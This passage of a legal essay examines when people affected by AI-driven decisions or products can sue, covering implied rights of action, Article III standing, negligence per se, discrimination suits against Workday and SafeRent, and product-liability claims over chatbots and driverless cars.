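The Court applied that test strictly in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025). South Carolina had excluded Planned Parenthood's clinics from Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, because they performed abortions. Julie Edwards, a patient, relied on a condition of federal funding that requires state plans to let "any individual eligible for medical assistance" obtain it from any qualified provider who will treat them. Although patients are the obvious beneficiaries of that condition, the Court held by six votes to three that it gave them no enforceable right.

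Justice Neil Gorsuch compared the Medicaid condition with a law that requires nursing homes to protect residents' rights, including "the right to choose a personal attending physician". Both provisions concern a patient's choice of doctor, but only the nursing-home law uses the word "right", and Congress adopted that wording in legislation that also amended the Medicaid condition. Gorsuch also noted that the condition is number 23 in a list of 87 things a state plan must contain, and that states need only "comply substantially" with the list to keep their funding. He concluded that the condition governed the state's dealings with the federal government.

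Part of the reasoning resembles *Astra*. The majority treated federal funding as something like a contract, under which a state must knowingly agree to face private suits. It also stressed that suits use public money that could otherwise pay for services, and that Congress should weigh this cost. Edwards's side argued that the official remedy, withholding Medicaid funds from a whole state, is so drastic that the government hardly ever uses it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, would have found a right in the statute's mandatory wording and focus on individuals. The majority thought that approach would let people sue over a large number of funding conditions.

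Much of the software that assesses poor Americans is used in federally funded programmes, so *Medina* applies directly to them. If Congress required state agencies to explain automated decisions as a condition of Medicaid funding, a patient could probably not enforce the requirement unless Congress also described the explanation as her right. Even then, she could not sue under section 1983 if Congress had replaced it with a more specific remedy. She might still have a constitutional claim, which does not depend on the wording of a statute.

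### One duty in two versions

A legislature that wants rejected applicants to receive explanations could write this:

> The Commissioner shall ensure that employers who use automated systems to screen job applicants adopt reasonable procedures for explaining rejections. The Commissioner may fine an employer that does not substantially comply.

Or it could write this:

> Every person who applies for a job has the right to a written explanation if an automated system contributed to her rejection. Within 30 days, the employer must tell her what information about her the system used and how that information affected the result. She may sue an employer that violates this right, in any state or federal court, for an order to provide the explanation, for her losses or $1,000, whichever is greater, and for her legal costs. The Commissioner's power to fine the employer does not limit her right to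 sue.

The applicant has no claim under the Commissioner's version, even though an employer could send the same letter under either text. That version opens by instructing an official, as section 602 did in *Sandoval*. It mentions employers next and applicants last, so applicants are about as far from the duty as the student was in *Gonzaga*. "Reasonable procedures" and "substantially comply" concern an employer's general record, so an employer could satisfy both and still ignore one applicant. The only remedy is a fine paid to the state.

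The longer version names a class of people, gives each member a right, lets them sue, and lists what a judge can order. The last sentence stops the employer from arguing that the Commissioner's powers rule out private suits. However, the text binds only the deployer. To sue the software supplier as well, an applicant would need the legislature to name it in the statute, because a judge who follows *Sandoval* won't add a defendant or a remedy that the statute leaves out.

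Most real statutory wording falls between the two, for example "an employer shall explain every rejection to the applicant". A federal court in 1964 might well have let the applicant sue on those words. The words are mandatory and plainly for her benefit, but so was the Medicaid condition, and they mention neither a right nor a remedy. A federal court today would almost certainly dismiss her case.

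### Why a federal court may still refuse to hear the claim

Even if a statute clearly gives an applicant the right to sue, a federal court may not hear the claim. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which the Supreme Court interprets as requiring a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury. Congress cannot waive this requirement.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a website that compiled profiles of people from public data, because his profile wrongly described him as wealthy, married and employed. He relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reporting companies to take reasonable steps to be accurate. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether he had suffered concrete harm. It explained that a bare procedural violation was not enough, and gave the example of a wrong postcode, which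 would rarely hurt anyone. Robins eventually established standing because an appeals court accepted that a false profile could damage his job prospects.

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) applied that principle to a class action. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses an alert that flagged possible matches with a US government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Its software compared only first and last names. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer saw the alert and refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people whose files carried the alert, and a jury awarded the whole class more than $60 million.

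The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that most of the class members suing TransUnion lacked standing. TransUnion had sent other businesses misleading reports about 1,853 class members, who had standing because telling a third party that someone may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but there was no proof that anyone outside the company had received it during the period in question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a drawer. He accepted that a risk of future harm might justify an injunction, but not damages.

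The class also sued over how TransUnion responded when people asked for their files. The company sent a copy that left out the alert, then a separate letter about the alert without the required summary of their rights. These claims are the closest in the case to a failure to explain, and only Ramirez had standing to bring them. No one else had shown that they had opened the letters, or that a proper mailing would have led them to do anything differently. The Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* objects that the majority reduced incomplete and misleading disclosures to "formatting violations", contrary to the jury's findings.

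If an employer unlawfully failed to explain its decisions to 8,185 rejected applicants, the missing letters alone would probably not entitle any of them to damages in federal court. Each applicant would have to show how the lack of an explanation harmed her. For example, she might prove that the software had attributed someone else's criminal record to her, and that she would have corrected the error while the job was still open. But to prove that, she would need the information the employer withheld. A class action would also be much harder, because every member must have standing to recover damages, as Inside Class Actions' *Supreme Court Confirms That Every Class Member Must Have Article III Standing* (2021) stresses.

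People who are denied information may still be able to sue after *TransUnion*. The class members in that case received their information in the wrong format, and Kavanaugh distinguished them from people who never receive it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue for records of a lobbying group's donors and spending because the information would help them vote. An applicant who asks only for her explanation, and can say how she would use it, has a better chance than one who asks for $1,000.

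### State courts

Article III's requirement of a concrete injury does not bind state courts, and Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the ruling might send cases without such an injury there. Federal statutes often allow people to sue in state court. If a company moves a case to federal court and the judge finds no concrete injury, the judge has to send it back. But state judges can impose similar requirements. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), a California appeals court rejected a job applicant's suit over a defective background-check notice because he had suffered no concrete harm.

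State courts are also freer to find implied rights of action in state statutes. *Sandoval* quotes Scalia's concession that creating claims "may be a proper function for common-law courts". New York courts still use a test close to the one in *Cort*, asking whether the plaintiff belongs to the class the legislature meant to protect, whether a private suit would promote the statute's purpose, and whether it would fit the legislative scheme. California courts look for clear evidence that the legislature intended to let people sue. The same AI statute could therefore let people sue in one state but not in another.

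### Using a broken safety rule to prove negligence

A person with an ordinary injury claim may not need a right to sue under the statute. In most American states she can sue for negligence and use the breach of a safety statute to prove that the defendant was careless, a doctrine called negligence per se. Judge Cardozo gave the classic explanation in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920). William Martin was driving a buggy at night without the lights New York law required when a car hit it and killed him. His widow sued the car's driver. Cardozo wrote that leaving off the lights without an excuse was "negligence in itself", and the ruling went against her because the negligence was her husband's.

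The statute must aim to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred, and the breach must have caused that harm. If a driverless car illegally passes a stopped school bus and hits a child getting off, the child easily meets both conditions, and her lawyer does not have to argue about how a reasonable driverless car behaves. Jane Doe's claim would depend on the statute's purpose. A law requiring chatbot companies to cut off users who threaten other people would protect her, but a law requiring them to respond to signs that a user is suicidal would not, even if the company had broken it when dealing with the same man.

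States disagree about how much breaching a statute proves. In some, it settles whether the defendant was careless. In California, it creates a presumption of carelessness that the defendant can rebut, and elsewhere it is only evidence for the jury. Some courts also require that the defendant already owe the victim a duty of care, and Doe and OpenAI dispute whether that duty exists. Others won't use a statute this way if the legislature has ruled out private suits, because they think it would let the plaintiff get around the ban.

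A person can bring this negligence claim against the developer or the deployer, whichever broke the rule. It works well for enforcing safety duties but hardly at all for duties to explain, because negligence law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, and failing to send an explanation causes neither.

English law has a separate claim, breach of statutory duty, in which the breach itself is the wrong and the claimant may not have to prove carelessness. In *Groves v Lord Wimborne* (1898), a boy lost an arm in unfenced machinery at an ironworks. The Factory Act provided for a fine of up to £100, but the Court of Appeal let him sue, partly because he had no guarantee of receiving any of it. The harm still has to be the kind Parliament wanted to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep overboard after a shipowner broke a rule requiring pens for animals on deck.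 The owner of the sheep lost because the pens were meant to prevent disease.

Modern English judges are much less willing to find such claims. In *X v Bedfordshire* (1995), the House of Lords required a duty that protects a limited class of people and a sign that Parliament meant to let them sue. This resembles the American test for implied rights, although English judges treat the lack of any other remedy as a point in the claimant's favour. Parliament has also removed the most useful examples. Since October 2013, workers generally cannot sue for breach of health and safety regulations as such and have to prove negligence, with the breach as evidence. A warehouse worker injured by an AI-controlled robot would therefore have to show that someone was careless, even if the robot's operator had plainly broken a safety regulation.

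## Which statutes let people sue over an AI decision about them?

If an employer or landlord uses software to reject someone, that person can already sue under discrimination statutes. Congress wrote a right to sue into these laws, so courts don't have to infer one, and the laws apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. They impose something close to a safety duty but don't require the employer or landlord to explain the decision. The employer or landlord is the obvious defendant, and the two leading cases, *Mobley v. Workday* and *Louis v. SafeRent*, are about whether people can also sue the software company. Most newer AI-specific statutes leave enforcement to an official.

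### Proving discrimination from the numbers

Under a theory called disparate impact, a rejected applicant must show that a particular practice causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group. She doesn't have to prove that anyone meant the software to exclude people like her. The Supreme Court accepted the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company's diploma and test requirements kept Black workers out of better jobs. In 1991, Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

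Suppose an employer's software screens 600 men and 400 women, and passes 180 of the men and 72 of the women to a recruiter. The selection rate is 30% for men and 18% for women, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than four standard deviations and courts have usually accepted two or three. But if the software had screened only 20 men and 20 women, and passed six men and four women, the ratio of 67% would be very weak evidence, because one more successful woman would raise it to 83%.

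The employer can then defend the software by showing that what it measures is related to the job and necessary to the business. The applicant can still win if the employer refused to adopt an equally effective method that excludes fewer people. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory stage in a selection process is unlawful even if the employer ends up hiring a balanced group, which makes it harder to excuse a biased screening tool by pointing to fair interviews afterwards.

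Age claims are harder to win because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. An applicant who wins a disparate impact case under Title VII can get back pay or a court order requiring the employer to hire her or stop using the tool, but she must prove intentional discrimination to get damages for distress or punitive damages.

### Can a software supplier be the employer's agent?

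Derek Mobley sued Workday under Title VII and the equivalent statutes on age and disability, which all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers in its July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. Judge Lin reasoned that it makes no difference whether a company that takes over the job of rejecting applicants uses software or staff reading CVs. Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin responded with the example of a supplier that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. An employer that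 didn't know this would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the supplier were not liable either, nobody would be.

She said, however, that a spreadsheet company would not become an employer's agent if the employer used its program to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over forty, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

Mobley had little direct evidence that software had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company. Software could infer his race and age from his CV, which lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. These facts, together with more than 100 rejections, were enough for the disparate impact claims to proceed. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination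 claims because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it.

The theory is weakest on control. In ordinary agency law, an agent works under the principal's control, and an employer can't inspect Workday's model or supervise each score. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that a right of control is enough even if unused, and that employers keep that right because they can switch features off, override a rejection or cancel the contract. That is a fair reading of agency law, but it is in tension with Lin's view that holding Workday separately liable was worthwhile partly because its customers did not seem to control its tools tightly. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that employers had enough control to make Workday their agent, but not so much that they were making the decisions themselves.

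Many hiring tools only recommend candidates to a recruiter. Chang would treat the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendation, which would have to be shown with evidence of how recruiters behave. He would not treat a company as an agent if it only publishes a model that employers run themselves, because it has accepted no task from them. The applicant could then sue only the employer. Applicants who sued another supplier, Eightfold, in January 2026 avoided the agency question by relying on credit-reporting law.

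California regulations from October 2025 adopt a version of the theory by defining an agent as anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated system. The agreement between Lin, the regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence that the theory is sound than Chang takes it to be, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling and the lawyers had good reason to borrow her wording.

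### *Mobley* in late 2026

The nationwide age claim that Lin allowed in May 2025 is a collective action, which people have to opt into. The only immediate effect of her ruling was that applicants could receive notice of the case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treated Workday's scoring system as a single policy, even though employers use the scores differently, because the answer to whether it disadvantages people over forty is the same for everyone. More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2025 Lin extended the claim to two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before.

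Workday then argued that the federal age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, which cover Illinois, Florida and several other states, agree, but Lin ruled against Workday on 6 March 2026. Workday had relied on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. HR Dive reports that Lin found the earlier decision she was following had not depended on deference. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. If the appeals court for the western states eventually sides with the other two, the federal age claims will fail whatever the software did.

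The plaintiffs also have claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In June 2026 Lin let those claims go forward, including for applicants who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also rejected the argument that Workday can be liable only if its customers are. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an employer's agent can be liable for its own conduct. A developer based in California may therefore face state discrimination claims from applicants across the country.

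On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions, which would include everyone affected unless they opt out. They cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent applications would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. Mobley's record therefore looks like more than bad luck, but a CV that recruiters disliked could explain it as easily as a biased score, and with this many applicants some people will have a record like his by chance.

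Workday opposed the motion on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. Its filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, make these points:

- each customer chooses whether to switch on the features and how to configure them
- there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people who joined
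- the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not

The last point is less damaging than it sounds, because most applications fail everywhere. The question is whether older applicants did worse than younger ones where the features were on. But Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company doesn't include it. Without ages, nobody can calculate the selection rates by age that the claim depends on. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. By then, more than four years after Mobley sued, no court will have decided whether the software discriminates.

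### Tenants and the SafeRent score

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment and received an email saying a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The service included a score from SafeRent, which screens tenants for landlords. Louis had a housing voucher, a public subsidy for rent. Housing authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented her. The firm says that SafeRent's algorithm ignored this and that landlords could not adjust the score.

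Louis and others sued in May 2022, alleging that the score violated the federal Fair Housing Act by disproportionately harming Black and Hispanic voucher holders, and also violated Massachusetts law, which bans discrimination against people who use vouchers. They did not need to prove that SafeRent was anyone's agent, because the Fair Housing Act prohibits anyone from making housing unavailable because of race, whereas the employment statutes apply only to listed kinds of defendant. The court largely refused to dismiss the case in July 2023 (National Consumer Law Center, *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*), so SafeRent had to defend a decision that landlords had formally made.

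SafeRent settled for $2.275 million without admitting fault, and Judge Angel Kelley gave final approval on 20 November 2024. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) certified two classes of rejected voucher holders, one based on income and the other limited to Black and Hispanic applicants. For five years, landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant does not currently hold a voucher, and SafeRent must omit the score and any accept-or-decline recommendation based on it from its reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

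The 2023 ruling binds no other court, and the settlement did not decide whether the score was unlawful. The settlement still helps voucher holders more than an explanation would have, because a letter telling Louis that the algorithm had ignored her voucher would not have stopped the next landlord from using the same score.

### What the federal government's retreat changes

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment statutes, filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. It took down its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025. That April, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

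None of this repeals Title VII, because a president cannot amend a statute. A rejected applicant still has to file a complaint with the EEOC before suing, but she can sue even if the agency drops it. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, expects few or no new federal cases and more claims from individuals and state agencies.

Applicants mainly lose access to evidence. The EEOC can demand an employer's hiring records while it investigates. An individual usually gets them only after her lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, so she has to make a plausible case without them, as Mobley did using the times on his rejection emails.

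### Statutes written for AI

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it to the end of June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with a narrower disclosure law due in January 2027. Like its replacement, the 2024 law left enforcement to the attorney general, so applicants could not have sued under it.

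Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, makes it unlawful to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate. Under the Act, disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem, and the fines go to the state. Mobley's case would fail under the Act both because he cannot show intent and because it gives him no right to sue.

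Illinois regulates AI in employment through its existing Human Rights Act. Since January 2026, an employer in Illinois commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring or promotion, or if it fails to give notice that it uses AI for these purposes. People can use the Act's ordinary procedure, which starts with a complaint to a state agency and can end in court, so legislators didn't have to argue over a new right to sue. The notice has to disclose that the employer uses AI, but it doesn't have to explain the AI's role in a decision.

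Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, in force since 1 October 2026, also strengthens existing discrimination claims by barring employers from using AI as a defence, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Mills calls it the strictest such provision in the country, which seems overstated because delegating a decision to software was already a weak defence.

| Law | Defendant | Duty | Remedy | Who may sue |
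|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employment discrimination statutes | Deployer; developer if it is the employer's agent, which courts have accepted only at an early stage | Safety: no unjustified disparate impact | Back pay, a job, court orders | The applicant, after a complaint to the EEOC |
| Fair Housing Act | Landlord; screening company, on the early ruling in *Louis* | Safety: no unjustified disparate impact | Damages, court orders | The tenant or applicant |
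| California Fair Employment and Housing Act | Deployer; developer acting as agent | Safety: no discrimination | Damages, court orders | The applicant, after a complaint to the state |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Deployer | Safety: no discriminatory effect. Also notice that the employer uses AI | Damages, a job, legal costs | The worker or applicant, after a complaint to the state |
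| Connecticut Senate Bill 5 | Deployer | Safety: no AI defence to a discrimination claim | Those of the underlying claim | Whoever has the underlying claim |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Developer and deployer | Safety: no intentional discrimination | Fines, court orders | The attorney general only |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (replaced) | Developer and deployer | Safety: reasonable care against discrimination | Fines, court orders | The attorney general only |
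| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189, from 2027 | Mainly the deployer | Explanation, and human review on request | Fines, court orders | The attorney general only |

Nearly all the laws that let people sue are discrimination laws, most of them passed decades before the software existed. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots is an exception. It lets anyone injured by a breach sue the company for at least $1,000 per violation, but its rules concern what a chatbot tells its users and do not cover decisions about applicants or tenants.

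### Would federal pre-emption end these claims?

Congress can pre-empt (override) state law, and the technology industry has asked it to do so for AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The ban exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like any comparable system. Ordinary state discrimination claims would probably have survived for that reason, but probably not Illinois's notice requirement, because it applies only to AI.

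In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 Act, and in April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Act. An executive order cannot itself override a state statute, so the task force must argue that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

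The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress would pre-empt state laws that place undue burdens on AI, but states could still enforce general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection. A rejected applicant's state discrimination claim would probably survive, and her federal claims would be unaffected. The recommendations would also bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Depending on how Congress worded it, that bar could stop Jane Doe's suit against OpenAI, which rests on California law and on what another person did with ChatGPT.

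## How did product liability reach bystanders, and does it cover AI?

The claim of the girl hit by a Waymo car falls under product liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay when a defective product injures someone. Discrimination statutes don't help her, because nobody turned her down for anything. American judges developed product liability for customers and did not extend its strictest form to bystanders (people injured by a product they neither bought nor used) until the 1960s.

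A product liability claim can be brought against whoever made or sold the product, so with AI it mostly reaches developers rather than deployers. It enforces a safety duty but gives nobody a right to an explanation, although a lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence of how its system works. American courts are still working out whether software is a product, while EU legislation treats it as one for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

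### From the buyer to the passer-by

After *Winterbottom*, judges let people outside a contract sue over a few products they considered dangerous in themselves, such as mislabelled poison. Cars were not among them when the wooden spokes of a wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick crumbled and the car collapsed, throwing him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick, which had bought the wheel from another company, argued that it owed care only to the dealer. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Cardozo rejected that argument because the dealer was almost the only person who certainly wouldn't use the car. He held that a manufacturer owes care to people other than its own customer, whatever its contracts say, if it can foresee that careless work will make the product dangerous and knows that those people will use it without new tests.

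May Donoghue, the claimant in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), drank some ginger beer that a friend had bought her in a café in Paisley, Scotland, and said that a decomposing snail then came out of the bottle. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that the manufacturer would owe her a duty of care if this was true. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must avoid careless acts that they can foresee would injure their neighbours, whom he defined as people "so closely and directly affected by my act" that he ought to have them in mind. This reasoning did not depend on Donoghue being a consumer, and in *Stennett v Hancock* (1939) an English judge applied it to a pedestrian struck by a piece of a lorry's wheel, ordering the repairer who had fitted it badly to pay her.

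These were all negligence claims, and a pedestrian usually doesn't know whether anyone in the factory was careless. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), about a home workshop tool that threw a piece of wood at its owner's head, California's highest court stopped requiring proof of carelessness. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it markets a product knowing that people will use it without checking for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The opinion, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Strict Products Liability*, drew on earlier decisions about products including a vaccine, hair dye, a skirt and an airplane. Most of those decisions had reached a similar result by finding a warranty in the sale, which made the right to recover look contractual.

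Two years later the American Law Institute put strict liability into its second *Restatement of Torts*. Section 402A made sellers liable to "the user or consumer" and left open whether anyone else could claim. According to an official comment, no court had yet allowed claims by others, such as a pedestrian hit by a car, and such people may have less reason to expect protection than someone who buys a product.

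In April 1962, another driver saw heavy sparks beneath the Rambler station wagon that Sandra Elmore had owned for six weeks. The Rambler swerved across the road and hit Anna May Waters's car. Both women sued American Motors and the dealer, but the trial judge ended the case before the defence presented any evidence. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court unanimously reversed his decision.

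Waters had neither bought nor used the Rambler. The California court reasoned that strict liability did not rest on a contract or on any assurance of safety, so she could claim without either. If anything, it added, "bystanders should be entitled to greater protection", because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer, while Waters had no such chance with the car coming towards her. Baron Alderson had argued nearly the opposite in 1842, saying that the coach driver could have made himself a party to the contract.

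*Elmore* also helps with proof. Nobody saw what failed, but the plaintiffs' engineer inferred from the sparks, a gouge in the road about 300 feet from the impact and the car's movement that the drive shaft had come loose. The court held that a jury could draw the same inference. A pedestrian's lawyer could likewise argue from a driverless car's behavior without first examining its software.

Courts in Michigan and Connecticut had already allowed bystanders' claims, and most other states followed. A year later the California Supreme Court noted that *Elmore* protects a category of people the Restatement does not cover. Britain extended protection to bystanders through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on a European directive and makes producers strictly liable to anyone injured by a defective product. But the Act defines products as goods and electricity, so it is unclear whether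 it covers software sold on its own. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

### Three kinds of defect and one struck pedestrian

Even under strict liability the pedestrian needs a defect to point to, and American law recognises defects in manufacturing, in warnings and in design.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, like a loose drive shaft. If the Waymo car that hit the girl in Santa Monica had a misaligned sensor, or was running the wrong version of its software, she could recover damages without showing that anyone was careless. This kind of defect is probably rarer in AI, since every copy of a trained model is the same, and a bad decision by the model usually comes from its design.

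A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger or how to avoid it. A manufacturer can't usefully warn a nine-year-old about a car she hasn't seen, but a bystander can base a claim on the manufacturer's failure to warn someone else, such as a human driver who would have paid more attention if warned.

A design defect is a danger in a product's intended design, and courts use two main tests to find one. The consumer expectations test asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It suits exploding bottles better than route-planning software, because most people have no particular expectations of such software. California allows the test only where everyday experience is enough to answer the question. The risk-utility test asks whether the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits, given what a safer design would have cost. Many states require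 the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The girl's lawyer could argue that the software should have driven more slowly past a line of cars at a school. Waymo has said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before it reached her (the limit is √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph). Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds every hundred metres, so this alternative design would impose very little burden.

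Waymo replies that, by its own modelling, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This comparison bears on what the public expects of a car, and it would matter a great deal if the claim were that the car drove carelessly. It matters less under the risk-utility test, which compares one feasible design with another. Waymo might do better to argue that any speed looks too high after a collision, and that jurors should judge the rule for every street where the software applies it, taking into account the risk that a following driver rear-ends a slow robotaxi.

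Her lawyer would also have to show that strict liability applies to Waymo. American courts impose it on businesses that sell, lease or otherwise distribute products, but generally not on those that provide services. Waymo keeps its cars and sells rides, so it could argue that it never put the car on the market. If that argument succeeded, she would have to prove negligence against Waymo or bring her product claim against the companies that sold it the car and its parts.

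### Is software a product?

American courts have long refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after consulting an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. They lost their product claim against the publisher. The federal appeals court distinguished the ideas in a book from its paper and binding, but remarked that software that fails to work as designed might be different.

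*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) shows how the legal definition of a product can defeat an outsider's claim. New Jersey judges used a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, to help decide whom to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind it after a man on pretrial release murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was not distributed commercially and consisted of information and guidance for judges. An affected person suing over a score has to overcome that reasoning.

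The ruling that comes closest to helping her is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as a component supplier. A developer that sells a model to other companies could face the same kind of claim.

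Conway was deciding only whether the case could go forward, and the companies settled with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the ruling. It is a trial court's decision about a user and does not bind other judges. But its reasoning does not depend on the victim having used the app, and under *Elmore* a product that is defective for a user is equally defective for a bystander.

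Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that the ruling did not address Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of content that other people supply. It suggests that calling a chatbot a product could weaken that defence later. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that judges in social media cases have drawn a similar line, blocking claims over other people's posts but allowing claims over the platform's own design or missing warnings. Claimants whose cases proceed must still establish duty, injury and causation, which the article shows can be difficult by citing *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a December decision on an online gambling company.

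### A verdict for two people beside a parked car

Nobody disputes that a car is a product, and the largest award to bystanders in a case about driving software followed a car crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

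Her family and Angulo argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly because it let drivers use the system on roads it wasn't meant for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Tesla blamed McGee alone, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate for a loss. The compensation figures are Tesla's share of losses that the jury valued at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its share of the fault,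 so the other two-thirds fell to McGee, who had settled separately. An outsider's recovery can therefore depend on how much the user can pay.

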